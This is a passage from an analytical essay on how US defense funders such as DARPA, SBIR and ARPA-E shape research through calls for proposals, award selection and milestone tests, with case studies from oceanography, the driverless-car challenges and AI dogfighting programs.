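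Researchers have also used military programs for their own purposes. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, recalled that after Congress tried in 1970 to stop the Defense Department from funding basic research, the office's submissions on AI stressed possible impact over theory, and his basic research budget was not cut. On the scout vehicle program, many university teams preferred algorithms that interested them scientifically, and the results often failed when engineers put them on a real vehicle. The official documents made this research look more military than it was.

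The strongest evidence on the other side comes from oceanography. In *Science on a Mission*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes studied how US Navy funding shaped the field. Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023) report in their review of the book that the Navy needed to know how sound travels underwater, so it drew attention to layers of rapid temperature change that almost everyone else had ignored. Research on those layers contributed to a major model of deep-ocean circulation. But secrecy kept data on the ocean floor from scientists who could have used it to assess plate tectonics, and marine biology was largely neglected, including the harm Navy technology did to sea life. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* mentions a 1965 proposal to study giant squid from a Navy-funded submersible, when sea life was a low priority for the Navy.

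Oreskes also gives a reason to be careful with recollections like Roberts's. Oceanographers liked to say they had "painted their projects blue", meaning they had made ordinary science look useful to the Navy. She argues that they more often painted them white afterwards, playing down military purposes that had guided the work. If she is right, scientists' own accounts are poor evidence of how free they were, and a list of the questions nobody studied is better.

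The physics and oceanography cases are compatible. Military money can enlarge a field and leave scientists free to choose their methods, while questions that do not interest the funder go unstudied. The funder's influence on which questions get studied should be strongest where one funder dominates. AI research now has rich commercial sponsors, so defense calls probably steer the field as a whole less than the Navy steered oceanography. They may matter more in university computing research, which depends heavily on the Defense Department's money.

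The dispute has practical consequences for researchers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, build on the Widder study and urge AI researchers to avoid military funding where they can, arguing that even the basic research it supports feeds weapons development. The calls show that officials want basic research to contribute to weapons, but finding out how often it does would require examining the awards and what later became of the research.

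### Choices in a call, and signs of narrowing

Whoever writes a call for proposals makes at least four choices that affect what researchers build. The alternatives below are invented, except for the internet video, but each could have appeared in a vision program in 2010.

| Choice | In the Mind's Eye call | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Recognizing actions in video | Recognizing when the software is unsure what it sees |
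| Setting | A ground robot watching an area for soldiers | Internet video, as in the IARPA call, or a hospital ward |
| Metric | 48 verbs in videos that DARPA supplied | False alarms about people doing nothing unusual |
| Methods | Learning from a few labeled examples | Any method whose errors a tester can trace |

Forbidding a method is the riskiest of these choices. The 2018 ban on deep learning may have protected other approaches when most of the field was pursuing that one, and deep learning was fragile. But within about two years the ban was out of step with the department's own calls. An author worried about fragility can instead require that the software keep working when lighting or camera angle changes, and let any method that meets the requirement compete.

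One sign that a call has narrowed a field is that most proposals use the same method, since the rules reserve these announcements for problems that should attract a variety of methods. Another is that the same method appears under unrelated topics. In the 2024 call for professors, the sections on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science all mention AI. That may only mean that AI is useful in all three, so a reviewer should check whether each problem still makes sense with the mention of AI removed.

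Comparing successive versions of the same call can also show that a purpose was dropped. In 2016 the neuroscience section of that program supported brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later versions the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI systems.

Missing questions are the hardest sign to spot, because no proposal mentions them. A program manager can look for them by reading civilian calls in the same field and by asking researchers who did not apply what they would have proposed. The manager should especially ask who is studying the harm that the funder's own technology might do. For decades, almost nobody studied how the Navy's technology might harm marine life.

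## Choosing small firms: specified topics and open topics

Officials who choose small firms for SBIR awards have less freedom than a DARPA manager, who can pick proposals largely on judgment. They score every proposal on the same criteria and fund the best ones until the money runs out. They influence what firms build mainly through the topic, which is the text that firms respond to. A specified topic describes the product the agency wants, while under an open topic, firms can propose any technology they think the service could use. From 2018 the Air Force ran both kinds at once, and economists have compared how the winners fared.

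### From topic to award

A technical specialist in a service or agency usually leads the writing of a specified topic, according to the National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026). Writing one takes two to four months and draws on suggestions from military and civilian colleagues. The Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency have also asked large contractors for ideas.

Only US firms with no more than 500 employees can apply. The Department of Defense's *Broad Agency Announcement and Commercial Solutions Opening*, a guide for applicants, lists award ceilings of $306,872 for Phase I and $2,045,816 for Phase II.

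Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, describe how the Air Force chooses. Officials first remove ineligible applications. Three evaluators, who are officers or civilian staff with expertise in the subject, then score the remaining proposals independently. The scores cover three things:

- **Technology:** whether the approach is sound and new.
- **Team:** whether these people can do the research and bring the result to market.
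- **Commercialization:** whether anyone is likely to buy the result.

Officials add up the scores, which losing firms never see, and rank the proposals within each topic. The budget determines how far down the ranking the awards go. A firm gains nothing by asking for less money than the maximum. A contracting officer then signs the awards, occasionally rejecting a winner for a business reason such as an ineligible cost.

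The commercialization score brings into the selection the idea of "dual-use", meaning that a technology has both civilian and military uses. The official criterion accepts sales to the government or the private sector, so the maker of the bandage drone can name mountain rescue teams as customers and the maker of the exploding drone can name the Army. The score therefore favors firms with a plausible market but does little to keep weapons out.

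### A specified topic: robot medics

In 2026 DARPA asked small firms for swarms of robots that could treat wounded soldiers. Peck (2026) explains in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that DARPA made the request because large battles would produce more casualties than medics could reach in time. The call, *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions*, is part of Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), a sister program in which the firm must share the work with a university or other research institution.

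DARPA listed four tasks in two pairs. The first pair was moving a casualty ten meters or onto a litter, and bracing a broken limb by having the robots lock themselves around it. The second was stopping severe bleeding, and giving medicine by injection or through a needle into bone. Each team had to manage at least one task from each pair, and DARPA promised to look more favorably on proposals that covered more.

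The topic also sets the order of work. Phase I lasts six months, and firms must start with a chosen design, because DARPA did not want to pay them to explore several. In this phase they show that the parts work separately, in a laboratory and on training dummies. In Phase II they have 18 months to build a system that works outdoors in poor weather and to demonstrate it on cadavers, animals or realistic models of patients. They must also plan how to win approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

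DARPA's *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions* (2026), a set of answers to bidders, came close to prescribing a design, although DARPA wrote that it was "not prescribing a design choice". A bidder asked whether some robots could move patients while others treated them. DARPA replied that it wanted identical robots, so that the swarm could lose one without losing an ability. A team that had planned one strong robot for dragging patients and one dexterous robot for treating them then had good reason to redesign or not bid.

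The topic closed on June 3, 2026. Under the release schedule in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Small Business Innovation Programs*, officials had until September 1 to evaluate proposals from that round and until November 30 to make awards, so a bidder could wait almost six months for a six-month contract.

Whether or not identical robots are the right idea, DARPA ensured that this competition would fund rescue robots, since no firm could win it by proposing an armed swarm.

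### How open topics differ

AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, started open topics to find what its call described as "unknown unknowns". A firm does not have to match a product description. It spends Phase I looking for someone in the Air Force who might buy its technology, and writes a report on whether the idea is feasible. The two kinds of competition looked very different between 2017 and 2019:

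| | Specified topics | Open topics |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the product | The Air Force | The firm |
| Average number of proposals per topic | 14 | 275 |
| Average number of proposals per award | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Typical Phase I award | $150,000 for nine months | $50,000 for three months |

Specified topics could be very narrow. One was for a replacement for the conductive silver paint used on advanced aircraft. A firm with a clever navigation program could submit it only if the Air Force had already asked for one.

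In 2022 Congress required every Pentagon component with an SBIR program to hold at least one open-topic competition a year, using the Air Force's version as the model.

### Firms just above and just below the line

Howell and colleagues focused on firms near the funding line to estimate the effect of an award. Comparing all winners with all losers would not show that effect, because evaluators try to pick better firms, which would probably do well anyway.

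Suppose a topic has money for ten awards. The firms ranked tenth and eleventh may be a point apart, and a slightly stricter evaluator could have reversed their order, yet only the tenth gets a contract. Over many competitions, the firms just above the cutoff should resemble those just below it in everything except the award. If the firms above the cutoff later do better, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

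The researchers had 21,365 Air Force proposals from 6,701 firms, submitted between 2003 and 2019. Their main sample was the 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They gave more weight to firms near the award cutoff and followed all of them until January 2023.

The comparison would be misleading if evaluators could raise their favorites' scores above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no cluster of firms just above it, and the firms on either side were alike in 11 characteristics recorded before the decision. Scores on individual criteria also often conflicted with the final outcome, as 81 percent of applicants either lost despite beating the weakest winner on at least one criterion or won despite scoring below the strongest loser on one.

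Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defense contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points. It also raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they raised a firm's chance of winning at least two more SBIR awards by 9.3 points.

The table below illustrates these numbers with 100 firms just below the line that would all win awards if the budget grew a little. Its first column uses the main sample's average to estimate how they would have done without an award. The estimate is rough because that sample includes some winners.

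| Number of firms out of 100 that later get | Without an award | With an open award | With a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defense contract outside SBIR | 17 | 28 | No gain |
| Venture capital | 9 | 21 | No gain |
| A patent | 11 | 20 | No gain |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3 | No gain | 12 |

The open awards would cost about $5 million and bring about 11 more firms into ordinary defense contracting, while the specified awards would cost about $15 million and bring in no additional firms that the study could detect.

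The exact numbers are less certain than the table suggests. The first row is compatible with anything from about 2 to 21 extra firms. Across all 21,365 proposals, the gains from an open award were about 7 points for contracts, 11 for venture capital and 9.5 for patents. The evidence that specified awards lead to more SBIR awards is weaker in the main sample, and the effect shrinks to about 3 points in the full data. The broad contrast between open and specified awards held in every check that Howell and colleagues reported.

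### Why open awards did better

Open topics attracted different firms. Nearly 10 percent of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2 percent of applicants to specified topics, and more were based in places such as Silicon Valley. An award might simply do more for firms like these. If so, the Air Force could keep its specified topics and advertise them to start-ups.

Howell and colleagues tested whether the gains from open topics depend on which firms apply. Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology barely changed the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to specified topics before trying an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 16 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and became statistically unclear after adjusting for firm characteristics, so the gain in investment probably depends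 partly on who applies.

Some specified topics were broader than others, which allowed another test. The researchers used software to measure how much the proposals in each topic varied, and treated the most varied third of topics as broad. The effect of awards on patenting was about 7 points higher in broad topics than in narrow ones, where awards reduced patenting.

The likely explanation is that firms know things about their technology that the Air Force does not. A company that makes warehouse robots may see a military use that no official would think to put in a topic. An open award pays the company to find a military customer, and the company can then show that customer's interest to investors. About half of the later defense contracts came from services other than the Air Force. This fits the explanation, because those services had no part in the award.

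The later contracts may not all be what the researchers call "technology adoption", because the data could link a contract to a firm but not to the technology in its SBIR proposal. One of their examples, Aevum, designs rockets that launch from drones. It won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months is too short to develop a rocket, so the award can at most have helped a product that was already well advanced.

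The measure may also be unfair to specified topics. A firm that develops a better aircraft coating might sell it to Lockheed Martin, and a count of the firm's own defense contracts would probably miss that sale. Specified topics cover many such parts. One author worked for the Air Force, and another advised the Defense Department without pay. These ties gave them access to losing firms' scores, which are never public, but they are also a reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

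### Anduril's first contract

Howell and colleagues report that Anduril's first contract with the US government was an Air Force open award in 2019, two years after the company's founding. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to go ahead with building "collaborative combat aircraft", large drones in a $6 billion program.

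Anduril already had venture capital and products aimed at the military, so it might well have found another way into defense contracting. Its case is better evidence of how easily a company could enter through open topics. One without a record of government contracts could propose its own technology, win a small award and begin meeting Air Force buyers. Under specified topics, it would have had to wait for one that fit its products.

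Anduril and its investors had decided what to build before the Air Force decided whether it was interested. The Air Force had not asked for autonomous weapons in the open topic, and makers of medical software could enter the same competition.

### What the funder gives up

In an open topic, officials can fund only the ideas that firms submit, and firms mostly propose what they already make or what investors will support. Some firm will probably propose better navigation, because it has both civilian and military buyers. A more reliable way for an operator to call back a drone may have no buyer until a customer requires it, and an open topic sets no such requirement.

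Howell and colleagues measure contracts, venture capital and patents, which count the same whether a firm makes an ambulance drone or an armed one. They show that open topics bring more firms and investment into defense, but not that the military got the technology it most needed or that the products were safer.

Some smaller agencies also told the National Academies that they received more open proposals than they could review, had difficulty finding evaluators who understood the proposals, and got many that did not fit their needs. The Missile Defense Agency found the process difficult too but liked the new companies it attracted. The Chemical and Biological Defense program received only 12 to 30 proposals, about as many as for its usual topics, and held two open competitions in 2024. The winner of an open topic may also have to find a buyer, while an official who writes a specified topic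 often has one in mind.

Some agencies, including DARPA, responded with "tailored" open topics, which limit the subject but let firms choose the product. The department's definition now allows an open topic to focus on one technology or mission. Tailored topics seem a sensible compromise, and the results for broader specified topics give them some support. DARPA could, for example, have asked for any machine that moves or treats a casualty without risking a medic. That would have kept the humanitarian purpose while letting teams propose different kinds of robots.

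Narrow topics still make sense when the agency knows exactly what it needs and few firms would think of making it. DARPA's *Active announcement topics* includes a 2026 competition for an autonomous device that collects blood from a donor, tests it and transfuses it in the field. Few start-ups would propose such a device unprompted, since civilian hospitals have blood banks.

The Air Force is also partly returning to topics based on its own needs. Open topics had largely replaced its specified ones, but in April AFWERX (2026) told companies that an Air Force program office must develop and submit each topic based on a requirement. AFWERX also planned to shift money towards Phase II. Large contractors may suggest topics to their customers in these offices, so firms can still influence a specified topic, but usually only if they already know the buyer.

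### How many firms to keep in the contest

After the first awards, the funder decides how many firms to pay for the next stage. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, studied this decision using data on the Navy's SBIR contests. About 40 percent of Phase I firms go on to Phase II, where they build prototypes, and at most one firm in each contest gets a contract to deliver the product to the Navy.

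Bhattacharya could not rerun the contests under different rules, so he built a mathematical model of them. In the model, firms spend more on research when they expect a better product and a larger reward, and the Pentagon buys a product only if it is worth more than it costs. Using the model and the size of real contracts, he estimated the value of the products and the cost of making them, then simulated the contests under other rules.

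He measured the results as surplus, the value of the new product minus the costs of research and delivery. According to a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, firms receive about half of the surplus they create. Inviting more firms into the later stages would raise total surplus by 25 percent, because much of the uncertainty about what will work remains after Phase I. Promising firms 61 percent of the surplus would raise the total by about 11 percent.

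The Pentagon would lose from both changes, since it pays for the extra research and keeps a smaller share of the gains. In the model, a Pentagon that cared only about its own return would cut competition to about half the current level and leave firms 34 percent of the surplus. A manager under pressure to save money therefore has a reason to drop firms early, even when keeping them would produce better technology overall.

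These percentages depend on the assumption that firms and the Pentagon both calculate well, and they apply to the Navy's contests in the period he studied. The point about timing applies more widely. An agency that drops most teams before anyone has tested a prototype has to choose from reports, which give it much less information than prototypes would.

### Repeat winners

Some firms, which critics call "SBIR mills", win SBIR awards year after year without selling much outside the program. According to Howell and colleagues, only about a quarter of the Defense Department's SBIR winners in 2019 had won no award in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy.

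Their results suggest that specified topics help to create the pattern. Winning a first specified award made a firm more likely to win others. The researchers compared firms of similar quality near the award cutoff, so better research is unlikely to explain the effect. Winners may learn how to write proposals or get to know the people who write topics. Open awards had no such effect, and nearly all applicants to open topics in 2020 were new to Air Force SBIR, but neither finding is very reassuring because open topics had existed for only two years.

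Repeated awards to one firm are not always a sign of waste. Erin Neal, a partner at Velocity Government Relations, which works with SBIR firms, told Zhang (2026), in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*, that many of them make things with no obvious civilian market. "You're not going to sell hypersonic missiles at Walmart," she said. Such a firm might serve the military well for years on research contracts alone. To tell useful firms from wasteful ones, an official can check whether anyone, including other contractors, has used what the firm developed, which the number of awards does not show.

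### The lapse and the new law

The dispute over repeat winners helped shut the program down. Congress has to renew SBIR every few years, and the program's authority ran out at the end of September 2025. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the Senate's small business committee, refused to renew it without reforms. She argued that large companies were crowding out truly small ones and that China was exploiting the program. Her bill would have capped each company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million and limited how many proposals it could submit. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to extend the program unchanged for a year while Congress negotiated.

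The lapse lasted more than six months, during which agencies released no new topics. Neal described her clients as "running on fumes". These firms could not easily turn to other defense funding, which often requires more finished technology. The lapse probably did the most harm to firms with only military customers, which the program's defenders wanted to protect.

Neal thought the Pentagon's threats to spend the money elsewhere helped force a compromise. The President signed the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) on April 13, renewing the program until September 30, 2031. The department published more than 90 topics that day. It spends about $3.1 billion a year on SBIR and STTR, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*, a report on a briefing by the programs' director, Regina Sims.

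Congress dropped the lifetime limit but kept a weaker restriction. It also added a new award of up to $30 million for firms whose products the military is close to buying. From fiscal year 2027, every agency must limit the number of proposals a firm can submit. Agencies can set the limit per year, per call for proposals or per topic, and can exempt up to 5 percent of their topics.

Supporters of limits want to stop firms from submitting too many proposals. Sims said members of Congress were concerned about a surge in proposals written with AI, which take up evaluators' time. Limits also push a firm to submit its best idea. Opponents reply that firms need many attempts because most proposals lose. Neal said companies usually submit seven or eight to win one or two, and that a yearly limit could be "the death of some of these companies".

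The department chose the least restrictive method. Sims announced that from October 2026 it would accept one proposal per firm for each topic. Open topics already had this limit, so the change affects only specified topics, where firms could often submit several proposals. It should reduce duplicate proposals, but it will do little about mills, because a firm with enough staff or AI could have answered each of the 90 topics published in April without exceeding the new limit.

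## Running a program towards a test

For years after choosing its researchers, a funder can change what they build, mainly by scheduling a test. Teams work on whatever will help them pass and put off the rest, so whoever designs the test controls much of what gets built.

### Phases, milestones and go/no-go decisions

A DARPA program usually lasts several years, and its manager divides it into phases. Each phase has milestones, which are results the teams must deliver by a set date. At the end of a phase, the manager makes a go/no-go decision by comparing a team's results with a target agreed beforehand, and either funds the next phase or ends the work.

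A manager funding the drone that navigates by camera might hire five teams for eighteen months and require each to fly across fifty meters of an unfamiliar building with the satellite signal jammed, touching a wall on no more than one flight in ten. Teams that pass go on to a building full of smoke. The manager pays for several teams because nobody knows at the start whose approach will work. The building and scoring rule form a shared benchmark, without which each team would report a success in conditions it had chosen itself.

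In a prize competition, the funder sets a test without giving entrants contracts. It announces a task and a sum, anyone eligible can try, and it pays only the winner. The funder risks little money, but it can't direct the entrants' work, and they need their own money to take part.

Most public funders leave researchers alone after awarding the money. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) treats the opposite practice, active project management, as a core element of the "ARPA model" that other agencies have copied from DARPA. DARPA itself has practiced it with varying rigor. In the 1960s and 1990s its managers mostly relied on choosing good people, while Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tether in the 2000s insisted on go/no-go reviews. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half. He was also moving the agency towards military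 applications, so the reviews may not have caused the drop, but university groups working on open questions do have trouble promising answers by a set date.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence, from chips to software, between 1983 and 1993. It is unusually well documented because DARPA let Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who studied it, into its archives. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of no other academics whom DARPA had given that access.

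One of its showpieces was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot scout that the contractor Martin Marietta built and drove near Denver. DARPA wanted a series of demonstrations in which the vehicle would follow a road, then steer around obstacles, then cross open country, and it judged progress by distance and speed. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at walking pace. By 1987 it reached roughly 20 kilometers an hour on the road, and researchers from the aerospace company Hughes had got it to cross some 600 meters of rough ground at 3 kilometers an hour.

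These were real advances for the time, but the engineers used the same test track day after day, and their software found the road largely by color, so shadows or mud could cause errors. The driving demonstrations didn't test scouting, which means finding the enemy, staying hidden and reporting back, and a vehicle can get faster on an empty track without getting better at those tasks. There were also no bystanders to avoid, and speed and distance didn't measure how easily a soldier could take back control.

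The demonstration schedule also affected the research. University software often failed on the real vehicle, and Martin Marietta had little time to repair it before the next demonstration. The Army never adopted the scout. The longest-lasting results came from Carnegie Mellon University, which began research on computer-controlled vehicles in 1984 with money from the same initiative and started building its first, Navlab 1, in 1986. Having a vehicle on campus probably helped, because researchers could test ideas on the road without waiting for a turn on the one in Denver. In 1995, Navlab 5 steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while the people aboard worked the pedals.

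### The driving challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Two years later DARPA, which Congress had allowed to award cash prizes, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over about 150 miles of the Mojave Desert.

No vehicle finished the race on March 13, 2004. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, 7.3 miles, and DARPA did not award the prize. The failure was clear, which is a merit in a test. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University won in just under seven hours with Stanley, a Volkswagen it had converted with help from one of the company's laboratories.

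Time decided the race, so teams gained a lot from cars that could see far ahead. A car that can judge only the next 25 meters has to drive slowly. Stanley's lasers measured the ground nearby, and its software used those measurements to learn what drivable ground looked like to its camera, which could see farther. Teams gained nothing from cars that could choose a route, because DARPA gave them a list of coordinates two hours before the start. They also had no incentive to make cars careful around people, because the organizers kept people off the course.

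DARPA filled some of these gaps in its Urban Challenge of November 2007. The vehicles had six hours to drive about 60 miles around a mock town on a closed air base in California. They had to merge and queue among other robots and human-driven cars, and judges penalized them for breaking traffic law. Six of the eleven finalists finished, with Carnegie Mellon first and Stanford second. The town still had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

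Every vehicle also had to carry an emergency stop that officials could trigger by radio. Making a vehicle easier to stop did not improve a team's ranking, but no team could leave the feature out. Making a safety property a condition of entry may work better than awarding points for it, because teams will give up some of those points when they can gain more from speed.

The contests supplied people and technology to the self-driving car industry. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's. That project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers without a driver. David Hall, an entrant in the desert race, went on to develop a spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used. DARPA's omission of pedestrians did little lasting harm because the companies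 had to work out how to avoid them before they could operate in a city. A weapon with no civilian buyer is less likely to have a later developer with a strong reason to fix such a gap.

The military got less from its own contest. By the end of 2015, fewer than a third of its ground combat vehicles were unmanned.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

DARPA's air-combat work also began with a contest, though one without a prize. In 2019 the agency announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program to build pilots' trust in software that can fight a dogfight, a close battle between aircraft within sight of each other. This was a large step because the military had used autonomy only for predictable tasks, such as keeping F-35s from hitting the ground (Defense News, 2024). DARPA (2019) presented the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, as a way to find more developers before it invited bids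 for ACE.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the trials, which its staff describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Eight teams, including small companies, a university institute and Lockheed Martin, wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one fights. They all used the laboratory's simulator and practiced against opponents the laboratory provided. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level whatever happened, while the hardest had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The teams met in three main events between November 2019 and August 2020.

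Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the exact scoring rule. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

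(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The value is 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet, and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its "health" ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Under this rule a program did best by pointing its aircraft's nose very precisely at the opponent at close range, from any direction. Pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at. Lockheed's entry included one program that tried to get behind its opponent and two "shooters" whose training reward ignored the direction the opponent was facing. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A fourth program chose among the other three ten times a second.

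The winner, a small company called Heron Systems, relied on accurate head-on gun attacks. Its software beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 in the final, then won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual reality headset. In the last fight, Banger survived the opening passes by maneuvering sharply out of the plane of the fight before losing. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

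Two different programs with perfect records against experts are good evidence that software could master this game. The game was much easier than air combat, in ways that favored software. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, motion and remaining health, with no sensor error. DeMay and colleagues themselves call this "perfect state information" unrealistic. The only other aircraft was always an enemy, so a program never had to identify a target or hold its fire, and no commander ever ordered it to stop.

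Lockheed's team also found a problem that a win-loss record would have hidden. When they ran an identical network on a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The software made 50 decisions a second, so the differences built up, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team worked around this by training with rounded numbers. The discrepancy may be the most useful finding of the trials for a funder who cares about assurance, though no one had set a milestone for it.

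DARPA had announced ACE before the trials began, and it is hard to see what result would have stopped the program. DeMay and colleagues list three questions the trials were meant to answer: whether software could learn to dogfight, whether DARPA could attract unusual companies, and whether an unusual program structure could speed up development. They answer yes to all three but do not say what result would have led them to answer no. This is forgivable in a preliminary exercise, but it matters more once the software is flying a real aircraft.

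That happened in December 2022, aboard the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, with software from ACE and one of the lab's own programs fighting simulated opponents. A safety pilot was on board. According to DARPA (2023), the flights had no major issues, but the results differed somewhat from the simulations.

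Less than a year after the teams first installed the software, it was dogfighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is based, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The teams began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to flying nose to nose. The program's update, quoted in DefenseScoop (2024), describes them as working "in advance of formal verification methods" for such software, which made step-by-step testing all the more necessary.

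Officials told Breaking Defense that the software "performed well in general" but withheld its record against the human pilot for "national security" reasons, so nobody outside the program knows who won. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called the tests "transformational", a claim readers could not check.

ACE mainly aimed to build pilots' trust in the software, rather than to win. The test pilot school helped to measure how far pilots trusted it to handle a dogfight while they attended to something else. But a program could raise trust with impressive demonstrations without improving the software, and a pilot who trusts bad software is worse off than one who doesn't. A better measure would be whether pilots take over in the fights that the software is about to mishandle and leave it alone in the others.

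In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program had flown a standard F-16. Engineers had converted the jet with a kit, without changing its core software. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) dates the converted jets' first flights to June and their first under AI control to July, after ground tests and simulation that began in 2024. The Air Force has converted several F-16s, which DARPA will use in its next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), on combat among several aircraft beyond visual range. Close-in mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters are now routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

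These programs have moved towards weapons that the services intend to buy. DARPA expects AIR's results to contribute to the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, the large drones that Anduril and another company are building. Shield AI, which makes military drones and the software that flies them, bought Heron in 2021.

The move beyond visual range also brings back identification, which the first contest left out. At that distance a pilot or program sees other aircraft only as sensor contacts, which might be enemies, allies or airliners, so telling them apart becomes a central part of the task. Intervening also gets harder. A pilot in one of the converted F-16s can take control from the software by flipping a switch, but the drones have no cockpit, and a pilot commanding them from another aircraft would need a radio link that an enemy can jam. DARPA concedes in its announcement that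 "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI, but it describes no test of identifying aircraft or calling one off.

### What managers do with a missed milestone

Most evidence on whether this kind of steering works comes from energy research. Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) on DARPA's model, and the agency opened its internal records to outside analysts. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no other ARPA agency had been studied quantitatively in this way. Their independence is limited, because two of the four sat on the committee that assessed ARPA-E and the other two worked for it as consultants.

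That committee's report, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), describes a routine that a DARPA manager would recognize. Every quarter the research team reports its progress and the program director rates the project. Green means that it is on track, yellow that it has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Directors gave 55 percent of the ratings as green, 38 percent as yellow and 7 percent as red. The ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

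| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of the projects rated red had improved three months later, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. A rule to cancel every project after two red quarters would therefore have canceled some that later finished.

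Directors stopped only 25 of 440 completed projects early, about 6 percent. The average project got an extra half-year and $0.2 million on top of an initial award that averaged $2.3 million. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team met one easily, the director might make the next one harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because ARPA-E's database often did not record changes to a milestone's target or date.

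These figures can be interpreted in two ways. Research is uncertain, so a manager who learns something should change the plan, and a fixed target would penalize teams for wrong initial guesses. But a director who can rewrite a milestone can also avoid ever having to say no to a team. An outsider cannot tell whether a change reflects good judgment or reluctance to say no without a record of the old target and the reason for changing it.

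A later study, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), suggests that directors at least responded to bad news. They often changed projects, especially their schedules, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget they had cut were less likely to produce early research results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This could be because the directors had picked out the weak projects or because the cuts did the damage.

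There is also evidence for leaving researchers alone. Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison of biomedical scientists, by Azoulay and others, in which those free to change direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose funder had fixed their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that active management suits problems with a measurable goal and technology at an early stage. For example, one ARPA-E program on storing electricity set a measurable cost target of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

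Some of this carries over to defense. DARPA managers also hold regular reviews and leave after a few years. About 70 percent of ARPA-E projects changed directors at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them. AIR changed managers in July 2026, when Brigadier General James Valpiani left DARPA and Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland took over. The deputy manager stayed on.

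The battery target is harder to transfer because combat autonomy has no equivalent of dollars per kilowatt-hour. The manager has to choose a proxy, such as kills in a simulator or miles of desert driven, and teams can get better at the proxy without getting better at the job. Secrecy makes this harder to notice. The ARPA-E analysts could count every red quarter, but outsiders cannot find out how many dogfights the X-62A won.

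### Signs of a bad test

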